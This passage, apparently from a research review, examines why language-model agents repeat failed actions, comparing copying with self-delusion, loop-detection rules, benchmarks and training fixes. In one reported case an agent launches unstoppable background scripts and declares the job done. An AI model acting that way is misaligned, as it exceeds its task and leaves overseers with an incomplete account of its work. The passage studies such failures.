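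log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C),

and the meaning part is

log P(a | C, a, o) − log P(a | C, a, n).

The two add up to −G.

In one test item, the model has to look up the events on a date. The correct call is `list_events(date='2026-09-19')`. Gumaan's script, not the model, puts a faulty call in the transcript, `list_events(date='September 19, 2026')`, which the calendar tool rejects because of the date format. Suppose this item behaves like the average for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and the model originally had a one in ten million chance of writing the faulty string. With the faulty call and a neutral reply in the transcript, the faulty string's log-probability rises by 9.91 nats, which raises the chance to about one in 500. Replacing the neutral reply with the actual error adds another 4.00 nats, which raises the chance to about one in nine.

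Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on such tool calls. The next table gives averages for each model. "Chance of repeating" is the failed call's share of the probability among four candidates: the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. An exact repeat means that the model would actually have written the failed call at temperature 0.

| Model | Copying part (nats) | Meaning part (nats) | Chance of repeating, before → after | Exact repeats after failure |
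|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | +21.7 | +2.2 | 14% → 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | +16.1 | +2.5 | 12% → 75% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +9.9 | +4.0 | 1% → 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +18.3 | +2.8 | 1% → 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +9.4 | +3.3 | 1% → 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +11.7 | +2.2 | 5% → 48% | 27% |

On average, recording the failure raised the chance of repeating the failed call from 0.06 to 0.54, and the copying part made up 83% of the rise in log-probability. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but it gained much less. Three of the six models would almost never have repeated the call exactly (last column), so a large rise in the chance of repeating, measured among four candidates, doesn't always lead to a repeated action.

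In the second environment, program repair, three of the models saw a faulty Python function and the Python interpreter's real output. The error message made the faulty program slightly less likely, but the copying part of the effect was typically about 61 times as large. In both environments, the total effect was close to one nat per token, the short unit of text in which a model writes, which multiplies the odds of every token in the failed action by about 2.8.

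Changing the error message made little difference, and a one-word error had nearly the same effect as a long one that named the right argument. Quoting the failed call inside the error message, as Python errors often do, raised the log-probability of a repeat by 0.71 nats, and a second failure of the same call added 3.33 nats. When the transcript showed a different wrong call failing, the log-probability of the original call was 13.71 nats lower than with the usual transcript. Most of the effect therefore comes from the particular string of the call, not from the presence of a failure.

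### What reduced the repeats

If the text of the call causes the problem, hiding that text from the model should help. Gumaan tried several harnesses in which Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps each. The model always wrote the most probable text.

| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
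|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps the call but blocks the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Describes the failure and blocks the call | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the failed step and retries | 33% | 80% | 67% |

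Deleting the failure from the transcript, which earlier work recommended, was by far the worst remedy here because it restores the exact text that led to the failed call. A model that always writes the most probable text must then write the same call again. At a higher temperature, each retry would be a new sample and might turn out differently, so the result does not show that clean restarts are bad in general. It does show that an agent can loop without seeing any of its previous attempts, so neither copying nor self-delusion can have caused those repeats.

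The description states the kind of error but leaves out the call, for example by saying that an argument to the calendar tool had the wrong format. In the scripted test, the description removed 76% of the rise in log-probability. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from explaining the error.

Reducing repeated calls did not lead to more solved tasks, and one run shows why. The model had converted 88 kilometres to miles and had to write the answer to a file, but it put Python code where the tool expected plain text. Under the usual harness, it made the same faulty call five times. When the harness blocked that call, the model added fragments of the error message as an extra argument, which also failed. When the harness replaced the call with a description, the model still wrote the same call five times. Since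 it no longer had an earlier call to copy, it apparently arrived at the same wrong answer each time from the task and the list of tools.

By contrast, the instruction not to repeat failed calls did not clearly reduce repeats, and in the scripted test it left their probability unchanged, but the model solved more tasks with it. Gumaan does not explain why. With 24 tasks and a single model of this size, the ranking of the harnesses is more informative than the exact percentages.

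### When worse information helps

Experiments with a mechanical puzzle give independent evidence that changing the transcript can break a loop. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) used a "lockbox" with four moving parts, some of which block others. The agent has 20 steps to free the last part and must work out from its attempts which part to move first. Using a robot arm on a real lockbox, OpenAI's o1 solved 8 of 10 trials with each of three kinds of input. It took longer when given a perfect description of the parts' positions than when it had to read them from camera images, which it misread about a fifth of the time.

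A simulation with GPT-4o tested whether the errors themselves were helping by reporting a false outcome with a set probability. With accurate reports, the model solved 23% of 30 trials. Success peaked at about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, then declined. A trial contained a loop if a series of at least three actions appeared twice. About 80% of trials with accurate reports contained a loop, and this share was about a quarter lower when 40% of the reports were false.

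If lock-in caused the loops, less reliable feedback should have produced more of them. A report that is wrong 40% of the time also gives little information about the lockbox, which suggests that GPT-4o made little use of accurate reports. A simpler explanation is that when a part will not move, the description stays the same, so the model gets almost the same text as before and repeats its answer. On this explanation, a false report can interrupt the repetition because it changes the text.

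Zenkri and Brock call this only a candidate mechanism. They found that loops and success were correlated across noise levels, but they did not test whether preventing loops would increase success. The agent also usually broke out of its loops, though often too late to finish the task.

### Repetition in ordinary text and in reasoning

Language models repeat themselves even when they have no environment to act on. According to Gumaan, Xu and colleagues showed in 2022 that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. Each repetition adds another copy, so the effect reinforces itself. Transformer components called induction heads partly explain this. They find an earlier place where the current text occurred and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

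Unlike a model generating ordinary text, an agent receives an error message from its environment each time a call fails. In Gumaan's test, these messages did not stop the reinforcement of repeated calls. The model was more likely to repeat a call that had failed twice than one that had failed once, even though the transcript then contained two error messages.

Much larger models also loop. In the *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), a model has to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3 looped in 66% of the games the researchers inspected, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 61%. In nearly all of these games, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had returned to an earlier state. On the hard tasks, Gemini 3 looped in 86% of games. It solved 10% of those, and all of the games in which it did not loop. These figures alone can't show that looping caused the failures, because hard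 games last longer and so offer more chances to loop.

A model that writes "I have been here before" has correctly identified its position. It could still return to a page because it falsely believes that page leads to the target. But the acknowledgement makes it unlikely that large models loop because they fail to notice that they are revisiting pages.

### A rival to the false belief, or the way it works

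Gumaan's failed calls came from a script, so the presence of a call in the transcript was enough to make the same call more likely. This is consistent with self-delusion, which doesn't require the model to have chosen the action. A model that conditions on its actions responds to the symbols in its context, so it would make the same inference from a scripted call as from its own.

Self-delusion requires a hidden fact that guided an informed expert. Nothing is hidden in the calendar example, where the prompt states the correct date format, or when a tool name is misspelled but the prompt lists all the tools. Yet the failed call became more likely for nearly every kind of error and every model. This supports copying as a rival explanation, because copying can cause repetition even when no relevant fact is hidden.

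The effect of the error messages supports the same conclusion. A self-deluding agent updates incorrectly on its actions but correctly on its observations, so a bad result still lowers its confidence in its belief. In Gumaan's tests of tool calls, the average effect was +14.50 nats from the presence of the call and +2.84 from the error message. These figures measure changes in the probability of a string, not of a belief. Even so, if self-delusion were the cause, the second figure should be negative, because a model that weighed evidence properly would treat an explicit rejection as close to conclusive.

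The other reading is that a network carries out the conditioning described by the theory through copying. People who write a name, a spelling or a file path once usually write it the same way again, because whatever led them to write it that way has not changed. Training on their text rewards a network for raising the probability of strings it has already seen. Induction heads can do this with little computation and without representing the reason behind the repetition. When the gambling agent pulls an arm and becomes more likely to pull it again, an observer who sees only the probabilities could describe this as copying.

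On this reading, a network can apply the habit where no informed author exists, and so make a crude form of the error described in the theory. Another version of the error involves no false belief about the world. A badly formatted date in a transcript is evidence that its author formats dates badly, so a good predictor would expect the author to do it again. This prediction is correct, and becomes harmful only because the harness carries out whatever the model predicts.

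A false belief that a file is in a certain folder should make every command that relies on it more likely, however it is worded, whereas copying should mainly make the old wording more likely. In Gumaan's test, replacing the call's text with a description left only a small part of the effect, which supports copying. But the description also left out the specific guess, such as the wrong date or file name, and a false belief would depend on that guess. The experiment therefore measures copying well but does not test for a false belief.

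These results may not carry over to the large models that most working agents use. Within the SmolLM2 family, the total effect shrank from 23.9 nats at 135 million parameters to 13.9 at 1.7 billion, and nearly all of the decline was in the copying part. Gumaan fitted a line through all six models that reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on the figure. The frequency bias in Gemma 2 had largely disappeared by 27 billion parameters. If copying fades with size, the loops of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 need another explanation, which could be greed, a wrong plan that the model keeps arriving at, or a false belief that none of these tests was built to detect.

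## How loops are detected and how common they are

The measured rate of looping depends on what counts as a loop. The language model DeepSeek-R1 spends at most 0.1% of its actions in loops by one published rule, but nearly all the models in a group that includes DeepSeek-R1 loop in more than 80% of their hard games by another.

### Four rules and one transcript

Suppose a software agent has to wait for a program to finish building and then read the log. The log is in a folder called `out`, where the agent never looks.

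| Step | Call | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `status build` | running |
| 2 | `status build` | running |
| 3 | `status build` | running |
| 4 | `status build` | finished |
| 5 | `open log.txt` | no such file |
| 6 | `list` | main.py, out/ |
| 7 | `open log.txt` | no such file |
| 8 | `list` | main.py, out/ |
| 9 | `open log.txt` | no such file |
| 10 | `open ./log.txt` | no such file |
| 11 | `print log.txt` | no such file |

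A reader would accept the waiting in steps 1 to 4, the first guess in step 5 and the look around in step 6, but the last five steps achieve nothing. The next table shows the results of applying four detection rules, ordered roughly from strict to loose.

| A step is part of a loop if | Steps flagged | Wasted steps caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier step had the same call and the same reply | 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 | 3 of 5 | 2 |
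| It is at least the third identical call in a row | 3, 4 | 0 of 5 | 2 |
| It is at least the third identical call within six steps | 3, 4, 9 | 1 of 5 | 2 |
| It leaves the environment in a state it was in before | All except 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 |

*DeLoop* (2026), which presents a training method for long-running agents, uses the first rule. The rule finds the alternation between opening and listing, but it also flags sensible waiting, because a second "running" adds nothing to the first. Small details in the replies can change what the rule flags. If the build tool reported its progress as a percentage, each reply would be new and the false alarms would disappear. If the error message included the time of day, every failed attempt would look new and the rule would miss the loop.

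*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* counted runs of three or more identical calls, regardless of the replies. OpenHands, an open-source software agent, uses a threshold of four. On this transcript, counting identical calls in a row flags only the waiting and misses the loop, because the agent alternates between two calls.

Counting repeats within a window of recent steps detects loops in which the agent alternates between actions. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) uses such a rule and counts a step as repeated if the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. Counting starts at the third attempt, so a single retry does not raise the count.

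The last rule suits mazes and other games in which every useful move changes the agent's position. It works badly for investigation, because reading a file or listing a folder can be useful even though it changes nothing. *TIDE* (2026), a set of measurements for language agents, narrows the rule by counting a return to an earlier state only if the agent immediately repeats the cycle that led there. This version would flag only steps 2 and 3 of the build transcript.

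In steps 10 and 11, the agent tries the same failing idea in new words, so every rule that compares calls misses the repetition. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) looks for consecutive steps with the same action or intent, using either a measure of similarity in meaning or a language model as judge. *Gym-Anything* (2026) had a language model summarise 2,981 runs in its own words without telling it which had succeeded, and a further pass matched the summaries to recurring patterns such as retry loops. Hiding the outcome is sensible because a judge that knows a run failed may be quicker to call its retries a loop.

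Comparing an agent's reasoning gives different results from comparing its calls. The institutes also counted attempts in which consecutive passages of reasoning were more than 75% similar in wording. For one model, this happened in 3.6% of attempts, while 12.4% contained three identical calls in a row. So in at least 70% of the attempts with repeated calls, the reasoning was not similar enough to be counted.

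People can raise false alarms as well. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents that had email, chat and command-line access. The agents' owner saw two of them replying to each other over and over, panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

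### Loops in the program

An agent can also run indefinitely because of how its harness is written. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for code paths that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reported 74 such paths, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

In one of these projects, the harness calls the model again whenever the model's reply contains a web search call, and each round makes the conversation longer. Nothing limits the number of rounds, so the program stops only when a reply contains no search call. Popular agent frameworks offer step limits, but Hou and colleagues point out that developers leave them out, set them badly or put them where they don't cover the repeated path.

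This kind of flaw explains why nothing stops a model that repeats the same search request, but not why the model repeats it. A step limit ends such a loop without improving the agent's choices. IAL-Scan deliberately excludes lack of progress that can't be detected from the code alone, so its results don't show how often agents choose badly. The 47 projects are less than 1% of those searched, but the true share may be higher, because checking the reported cases doesn't reveal how many the tool missed.

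Agents can write programs that never stop. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent to watch a file and keep its timestamp up to date. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. None of the detection rules above would detect this, because the agent made each call only once. In another test, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they were still doing so nine days later. False belief isn't needed to explain that loop, because the agents were following instructions.

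### From GPT-4 to the present

Loops were a common way for early language agents to fail. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 12 tasks, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. For one of the agents, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in a repetitive loop. This is only a handful of runs, because each agent had just 12 tasks, and people rather than a fixed rule decided when an agent was stuck. One agent kept clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting site and, in a different task that involved counting the dogs in a picture, kept running a Python script that failed.

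All four agents ran at temperature 0, and Kinniment and colleagues warned that the loops might be sensitive to small changes in temperature, training or harness. They also thought loops were unlikely to decrease predictably as models grew.

*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested several models released in 2024 on the first 100 steps of Phoenix, an Atari game in which the player shoots at birds. Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated a single action almost throughout in more than 60% of its games. Holding down the fire button in Phoenix produces only one shot, so no model scored better than random play. The prompt did not explain the rules and the models never saw their score, so they had much less reason to try a different action than an agent that reads an error message after every attempt.

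By 2026, the differences between models had become very large. *TIDE* gives the loop ratio, the percentage of all actions spent repeating a cycle, for 17 models in five environments. The table shows eight of the models. FrozenLake is a small grid with holes to avoid, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Model | FrozenLake | WebShop | BlocksWorld | ALFWorld | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
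| Mistral-7B | 63.3 | 17.5 | 51.0 | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0 | 36.7 | 15.8 | 0.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24.3 | 2.6 | 12.3 | 0.2 | 21.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4 | 35.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

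Larger models usually loop less, contrary to what Kinniment and colleagues expected. In FrozenLake, however, the larger Qwen model looped slightly more than the smaller one. Extended reasoning has no consistent effect. Phi-4-reasoning looped much less than Phi-4 in FrozenLake but far more in WebShop.

A model can also fail without looping. DeepSeek-R1 completed only 38% of the WebShop tasks, with a loop ratio of 0.1%.

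Some recent agents loop a great deal. *Stop Going in Circles*, from November 2026, tested a model called Jev. Jev picked the right tool in all 200 cases of a test that required one choice per case, but in interactive tasks on three benchmarks, repeated steps made up 48%, 88% and 77% of the steps in its failed episodes. These percentages are calculated from the pooled steps of all failed episodes, so a few very long loops can raise them considerably.

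### Recovering from a wrong turn

The *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* counts a loop whenever a model visits a page twice in its link-following game. It also measures recovery, the share of looping games that the model still wins. A game lasts at most 30 steps. The shortest route takes 3 or 4 links in an easy game, 5 or 6 in a medium one, and 7 or 8 in a hard one.

| Difficulty | Model | Games with a loop | Looping games won |
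|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gemini 3 | 13% | 62% |
| Medium | Kimi K2 | 73% | 29% |
| Medium | Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 17% |
| Hard | Gemini 3 | 86% | 10% |
| Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 12% |

(The paper's main text gives the last figure as 1%, which can't be right. Opus 4.5 won 18 of 100 hard games, and only eight of the 100 were free of loops, so it must have won at least ten with a loop.)

In easy games, a model that loops often still reaches its goal. In hard games, some models returned to the same page many times. GPT-5 Nano visited its most frequent page 7.1 times on average, and Kimi K2 6.2 times.

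These results are compatible with the tiny loop ratios in *TIDE*. A model that returns once to a page and then tries another link has looped by the WikiRace rule but not by the *TIDE* rule. WikiRace also counts games while *TIDE* counts actions, and hard WikiRace games are difficult for every model. The 66% and 61% loop rates come from a reading of only 18 WikiRace transcripts per model, half of them chosen because the model had lost, so they are not typical.

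The strongest models tested on WikiRace date from 2025 and early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Gemini 3.1 did best, winning 29% of its hard games, compared with 23% for Gemini 3.

### False beliefs in the transcripts

In one WikiRace game, Claude Opus 4.5 held a false belief until its time ran out. It had to reach the page for Sječevac, a village in Croatia. At its second step, it wrote that the village was in the Serbian municipality of Brus, and it went on to visit the pages of several Serbian towns. At step 15 it was on the page for Croatia, from which Gemini 3 reached the village in three more links, but Opus went back to Serbia and lost.

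The model believed the village was in the wrong country before it had visited any Serbian page, so this error cannot have come from its own actions. But it first placed the village in Brus, and by step 15 it placed it near Trstenik, a town whose page it had visited in the meantime. This change could be self-delusion, if the model took its own visit as a sign that Trstenik was relevant. The model could also have picked a plausible Serbian town from the list of visited pages in the prompt, and we cannot determine which happened from one transcript.

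In another game, Gemini 3 spent most of steps 8 to 30 going back and forth between the pages for Bawal and Rewari, two places in India. It had correctly inferred that the target village was in that area. Each time, it predicted that the other page would probably list the village, although it had already visited that page and found no link to the village. The prompt contained the titles of the visited pages but none of the model's earlier reasoning, so the model may have produced the same poor plan again from nearly the same information.

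*Agents of Chaos* describes a more literal confusion of actions with observations. An agent called Flux saw its own chat messages labelled with its user name and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code so that the two could compare. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what was happening and ended the conversation. Flux was wrong about who had written the messages, whereas a self-deluding agent can know that an action was its own and still draw a false conclusion from it.

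### Why loops and failure go together

Across the WikiRace models, the success rate is about ten percentage points lower for each ten-point increase in loop frequency. But lost games last longer and so give a model more chances to loop, which alone could produce this correlation.

Loops can look dangerous even if they do no harm, because longer games have more chances to contain one. If every step carried a 5% chance of returning to an old page, a game won in 8 steps would have a 34% chance of containing a loop, compared with 79% for a game lost after 30 steps. Difficulty also links loops to losing, since a hard game makes both wandering and losing more likely. Sometimes going back is even the best move, as when a page leads nowhere.

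*TIDE* concludes from similar correlations that avoiding loops is necessary for efficient progress, but correlations cannot establish this. A fairer comparison would take only games that reached step 10 and compare the win rates of those with and without a loop by then. This would remove the effect of game length but not of difficulty. Removing both would require blocking repeats in a random half of the runs. Gumaan came close to this with a small test of a harness that blocked failed calls, which reduced repeats but did not increase the number of tasks solved.

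### Four tests for a false belief

Researchers can find out why an agent repeats itself by changing something in its situation, provided the possible causes predict different results. They cannot identify the cause just by counting repeats. The table compares self-delusion with two other possible causes, copying and unfamiliar states.

| Test | Self-delusion | Copying | Unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
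| Ask for a forecast before each attempt | Too high once the agent has chosen, and may stay high after failures | Can fall after a failure while the action continues | Unreliable in no particular direction |
| Compare a chosen action with a forced one | Belief rises after a choice, but less after an action labelled as random | The action's text becomes more likely in both cases | Depends on how unusual the transcript looks |
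| Make feedback more informative | Loops fade once feedback is reliable enough | Little change if the wording varies equally | Helps only if the feedback resembles the training data |
| Remove past actions but keep observations | Fewer loops | Fewer loops | No clear prediction, and possibly more loops |

Asking an agent to forecast its success can help distinguish delusion from copying. In the version of the prize-or-frog problem where the expert is right 90% of the time, a deluded agent would give each box a 50% chance of holding the prize before choosing, and the chosen box a 90% chance afterwards. An agent that only copies might forecast failure and still act the same way. The experimenter should ask for the forecast in a copy of the transcript and keep the exchange out of the original, because an extra question there could break the loop.

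The padlock experiment similarly measured the probability that a small transformer assigned to the lock opening, which was far too high. For language agents, *TIDE* reports that loops are associated with overconfidence. Self-delusion could explain this association, but so could overconfidence that was present before the model's first action.

In a **forced-action** test, the harness sometimes replaces the agent's choice with a random action and then checks what the agent believes. The harness has to label the random action as random, because otherwise it would look identical to a chosen action in the transcript. The test works best when the agent considers several actions about equally good. Otherwise, its confidence after a choice may only reflect its reasons for choosing.

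In earlier experiments, Gumaan scripted failed calls, and Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 random histories. Neither experiment compared these forced actions with ones the model had chosen itself.

Self-delusion gives the most distinctive prediction about feedback, which is that false beliefs should fade above a threshold given by the lock-in calculation. Swamy and colleagues found sharp transitions of this kind in learners that calculate exact probabilities. But in the closest test on a language model, Zenkri and Brock's simulated lockbox, false reports made GPT-4o loop less.

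Zenkri and Brock found that loops became more common again at higher noise levels. The variety that false reports add to the transcript seemed a likely reason for the earlier drop, but it would not explain this rise, because reports that are false 60% of the time vary just as much as reports that are false 40% of the time. Either variety is not the whole explanation or 30 trials per noise level were too few to show the pattern clearly. A cleaner test would reword every report at random and change only how often the reports are true.

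Removing past actions from the transcript can show whether self-delusion or copying is causing a loop, as opposed to a bad plan that the agent keeps deriving from the task description. It can't show which of the two is the cause, because both need the actions to be in the transcript. To separate them, the harness could replace each call with a paraphrase that keeps the agent's guess, such as "looked for the log in the main folder". This should weaken copying much more than it weakens a false belief.

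Ruoss and colleagues tested models without a record of their past actions because they had noticed that models tended to get stuck repeating the previous one. The models had to reach a target in a grid, with one expert demonstration in the prompt. Most did worse without their past actions, and in one setting GPT-4o's success rate fell from 76% to 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception when it received the grid as an image, and its success rate rose from 53% to 68% in one such setting. *TIDE* removed the whole history, including observations, and several models then did better in FrozenLake.

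Both experiments measured performance, not how often the models repeated themselves. An agent may need its past actions to make sense of what it observes, so a lower score doesn't show that the actions were harmless. The grid test could not have detected self-delusion, because the target was always in view and nothing else in the grid was hidden. Ruoss and colleagues chose mostly tasks without hidden information, partly to avoid the self-delusion that can arise when an agent imitates an expert who knows more than it does.

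## Training an agent on the consequences of its own actions

A model can learn how little evidence its own guesses provide if it trains on those guesses and their consequences. Ortega and colleagues developed a method called counterfactual teaching that does this when an expert is available.

### Counterfactual teaching

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The expert sees θ and the transcript so far. The agent sees only the transcript.
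2. The agent gives a probability to each action the expert might take next.
3. The agent draws its own action from those probabilities and performs it. The action and its result go into the transcript.
4. The expert names the action that he or she would have taken instead.
5. The agent's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The expert's answer never enters the transcript.

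Training never penalises the agent for what it did, only for giving too little probability to what the expert would have done.

In a two-round example of the prize-or-frog problem, the prize is in box 1 and an expert always names the right box. The agent gets only a glimpse into each box, and 30% of glimpses mislead, as before. In round 1 the agent gives each box 50%, draws box 2 and sees something like a frog. The expert names box 1, so the agent's loss is ln 2, or 0.69. In round 2 the expert names box 1 again. If the agent has taken its own choice of box 2 as evidence that the prize is there and gives box 1 only 1%, its loss is 4.6, and training raises the probability it gives box 1.

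The same transcript can also arise when the prize is in box 2 and the glimpse is misleading. The table shows how often each case occurs in 1,000 expert recordings and in 1,000 episodes of counterfactual teaching.

| Who opened box 2 in round 1 | Episodes with a frog-like glimpse | Expert's next choice is box 1 | Expert's next choice is box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| The agent | 250 | 175 | 75 |

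A clone trained on the recordings learns to open box 2 again every time. The agent trained on its own choices learns to open box 1 70% of the time, which is the correct probability that the prize is there.

### Why its actions stop counting as evidence

The log-loss is lowest when the agent's probabilities match how often the expert gives each answer after a given transcript. That depends on how often each θ occurs together with the transcript, which is proportional to

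P(θ) × Π P(aᵢ | a₁, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁) × Π P(oᵢ | θ, a₁, o₁, …, aᵢ).

The middle product holds the agent's own action probabilities. The agent chose its actions without seeing θ, so this product is the same for every θ and cancels. The prior and the observation probabilities then give P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ). The agent therefore learns the Bayesian control rule without anyone programming an intervention into it.

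The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the answer and that training reaches the best fit. It also requires an expert who can say what to do after mistakes that no expert would make.

### DAgger collects the same data for another reason

DAgger also relies on an expert's labels for the situations the learner encounters, but it uses them to teach the learner how to act in states that the recordings don't cover. Swamy and colleagues point out that counterfactual teaching with a log-loss is equivalent to FORWARD, an older interactive method that trains a separate policy for each time step.

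In simple cases, either reason can apply without the other. A clone that steers slightly badly drifts towards the edge of the road, where no expert drove, so it needs DAgger's labels even if nothing is hidden from it. In the five-armed gambling game, any sequence of pulls can occur in the recordings, and a learner can predict the expert perfectly. When it does, DAgger's reason for the labels no longer applies, but the learner still needs them because θ is hidden.

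The reason for training on the agent's own runs also affects which data to keep. DAgger normally begins with the expert's recordings and adds labelled runs. If we pool the two rows of the table, box 1 is the expert's next choice in 175 of 400 cases, so the learner would open it only 44% of the time. With ten times as many of the agent's own episodes, the figure rises to 66%. The expert's recordings don't harm a learner that only needs wider coverage, but they preserve some of the delusion in a learner that lacks θ.

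### Where recordings run out

Suppose a trainer tries counterfactual teaching using only recordings of an expert. In one recording, the expert opens box 1 and finds the prize, but the agent chooses box 2. The trainer can still calculate the loss for this round, but the recording doesn't show what was in box 2.

The trainer might switch to another recording that starts with box 2. Every such recording comes from an episode where the prize was in box 2, so the agent would find a prize there too. It would then learn that whichever box it opens contains the prize, which is the original delusion.

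Extra assumptions can sometimes make up for the missing information. In the gambling game, suppose the designers know that one arm is best throughout each episode and that the expert favours it. They can then usually identify θ from the arm the expert pulled most, estimate how often each arm pays out under each θ, and calculate how the agent should respond to its own pulls. This method fails if the expert was still learning or if the best arm changed during an episode. It can't work for the original prize-or-frog records, because nobody ever opened a wrong box.

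In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called the general problem open, and two later treatments of the theory do not solve it. Swamy and colleagues' guarantees apply to learners that interact with the environment. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* covers only retraining on the model's own outputs. For ordinary text, it is hard to see what the assumption would be, since nobody can list the facts that guided its writers.

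### Learning without an expert who knows θ

Retraining removed most of the padlock model's false confidence without an expert present, because its failures were evidence that its guesses were uninformed. Reinforcement learning also exposes an agent to its failures, and it rewards the agent for avoiding them. It can therefore teach actions that the expert never takes, which counterfactual teaching can't. In the fuse example, an agent that learns only from the electrician won't learn to test the lights, because the electrician never does, but an agent rewarded when the lights come on might learn to.

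A single reward at the end gives little information about which of many steps was wrong. On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes a student model writing an answer and a teacher model giving its own probabilities for the next token at every position in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Often the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as the solution. In one variant, the teacher sees the error message from running the student's program, so it can lower the probability of the tokens that caused the error.

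If the teacher sees θ, this is close to counterfactual teaching, except that the teacher gives a probability for every action instead of naming one. How close it is depends on how the distance between the two models is measured. The forward KL divergence averages the log-ratio of their probabilities over the teacher's choices, and minimising it gives the same result as counterfactual teaching. The reverse KL divergence averages over the student's choices, and minimising it produces an overconfident student. Suppose that after the frog-like glimpse the teacher gives box 1 a probability of 99% in 70% of episodes, and gives box 2 a probability of 99% in the rest. Minimising the forward divergence trains the student to choose box 1 with probability 70%, while minimising the reverse divergence raises this to 86%.

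However, most language-model teachers don't see θ. A teacher with the same information as the student reads the student's failed actions in the transcript and may take them as evidence or copy them, in which case the student would learn the same mistake.

### What informed teachers pass on

A student trained to imitate a teacher that has more information can end up copying behaviour that makes sense only with that information. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a seven-billion-parameter model 100 mathematics problems. The model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times per answer when it worked alone, but only about 9 times when its prompt included the full solution.

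They then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Training on answers it wrote without help lowered its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on answers it wrote after being shown the solution lowered the score to 20.2%. On-policy training with a teacher that saw the solution reduced the score by about 40% of its original value. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score slightly.

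In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) separated the teacher's information from the training method. They trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, on its own attempts and tested it on three competitions.

| Teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Larger model, same information | 39.2% |
| Larger model, shown the solution | 35.0% |
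| The same small model, shown the solution | 30.8% |

The teacher that was given the solution discouraged words that signal reconsideration, while the teacher with the same information as the student had encouraged them. Afterwards, the student checked its work less and backtracked less. An agent that has lost these habits might well be slower to abandon a failing command, although neither study measured repeated actions.

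Stated confidence shows the problem more directly. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that saw expert demonstrations to train Qwen3-8B to use software tools. The student's average confidence rose from 97.1% to 99.6%, while its accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 67.6%. Its confidence also became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6%, largely because many answers tied at the highest confidence.

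The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank slightly in the paper's figures, from 32.4 to 32.0 points, although the paper describes it as growing. On science questions it shrank by more than ten points. The training passed on the teacher's near-certainty to a student model that was already far too confident. Zhang and colleagues corrected this by replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's measured success rate. Average confidence on the tool tasks then fell to 69.9%, while accuracy was 70.6%.

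The student learns this overconfidence from its teacher, whereas a self-deluding agent infers its confidence from its own action. Either could make an agent persist with a bad plan.

A student can also stop looking for information that its teacher already had. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the teacher saw a close-up of the part of an image that held the answer, while the student saw the whole image and could call a zoom tool. Distillation cut the rate of zoom calls to 48.3% with one training target and 13.0% with another, and false affirmations rose by 8.6 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively.

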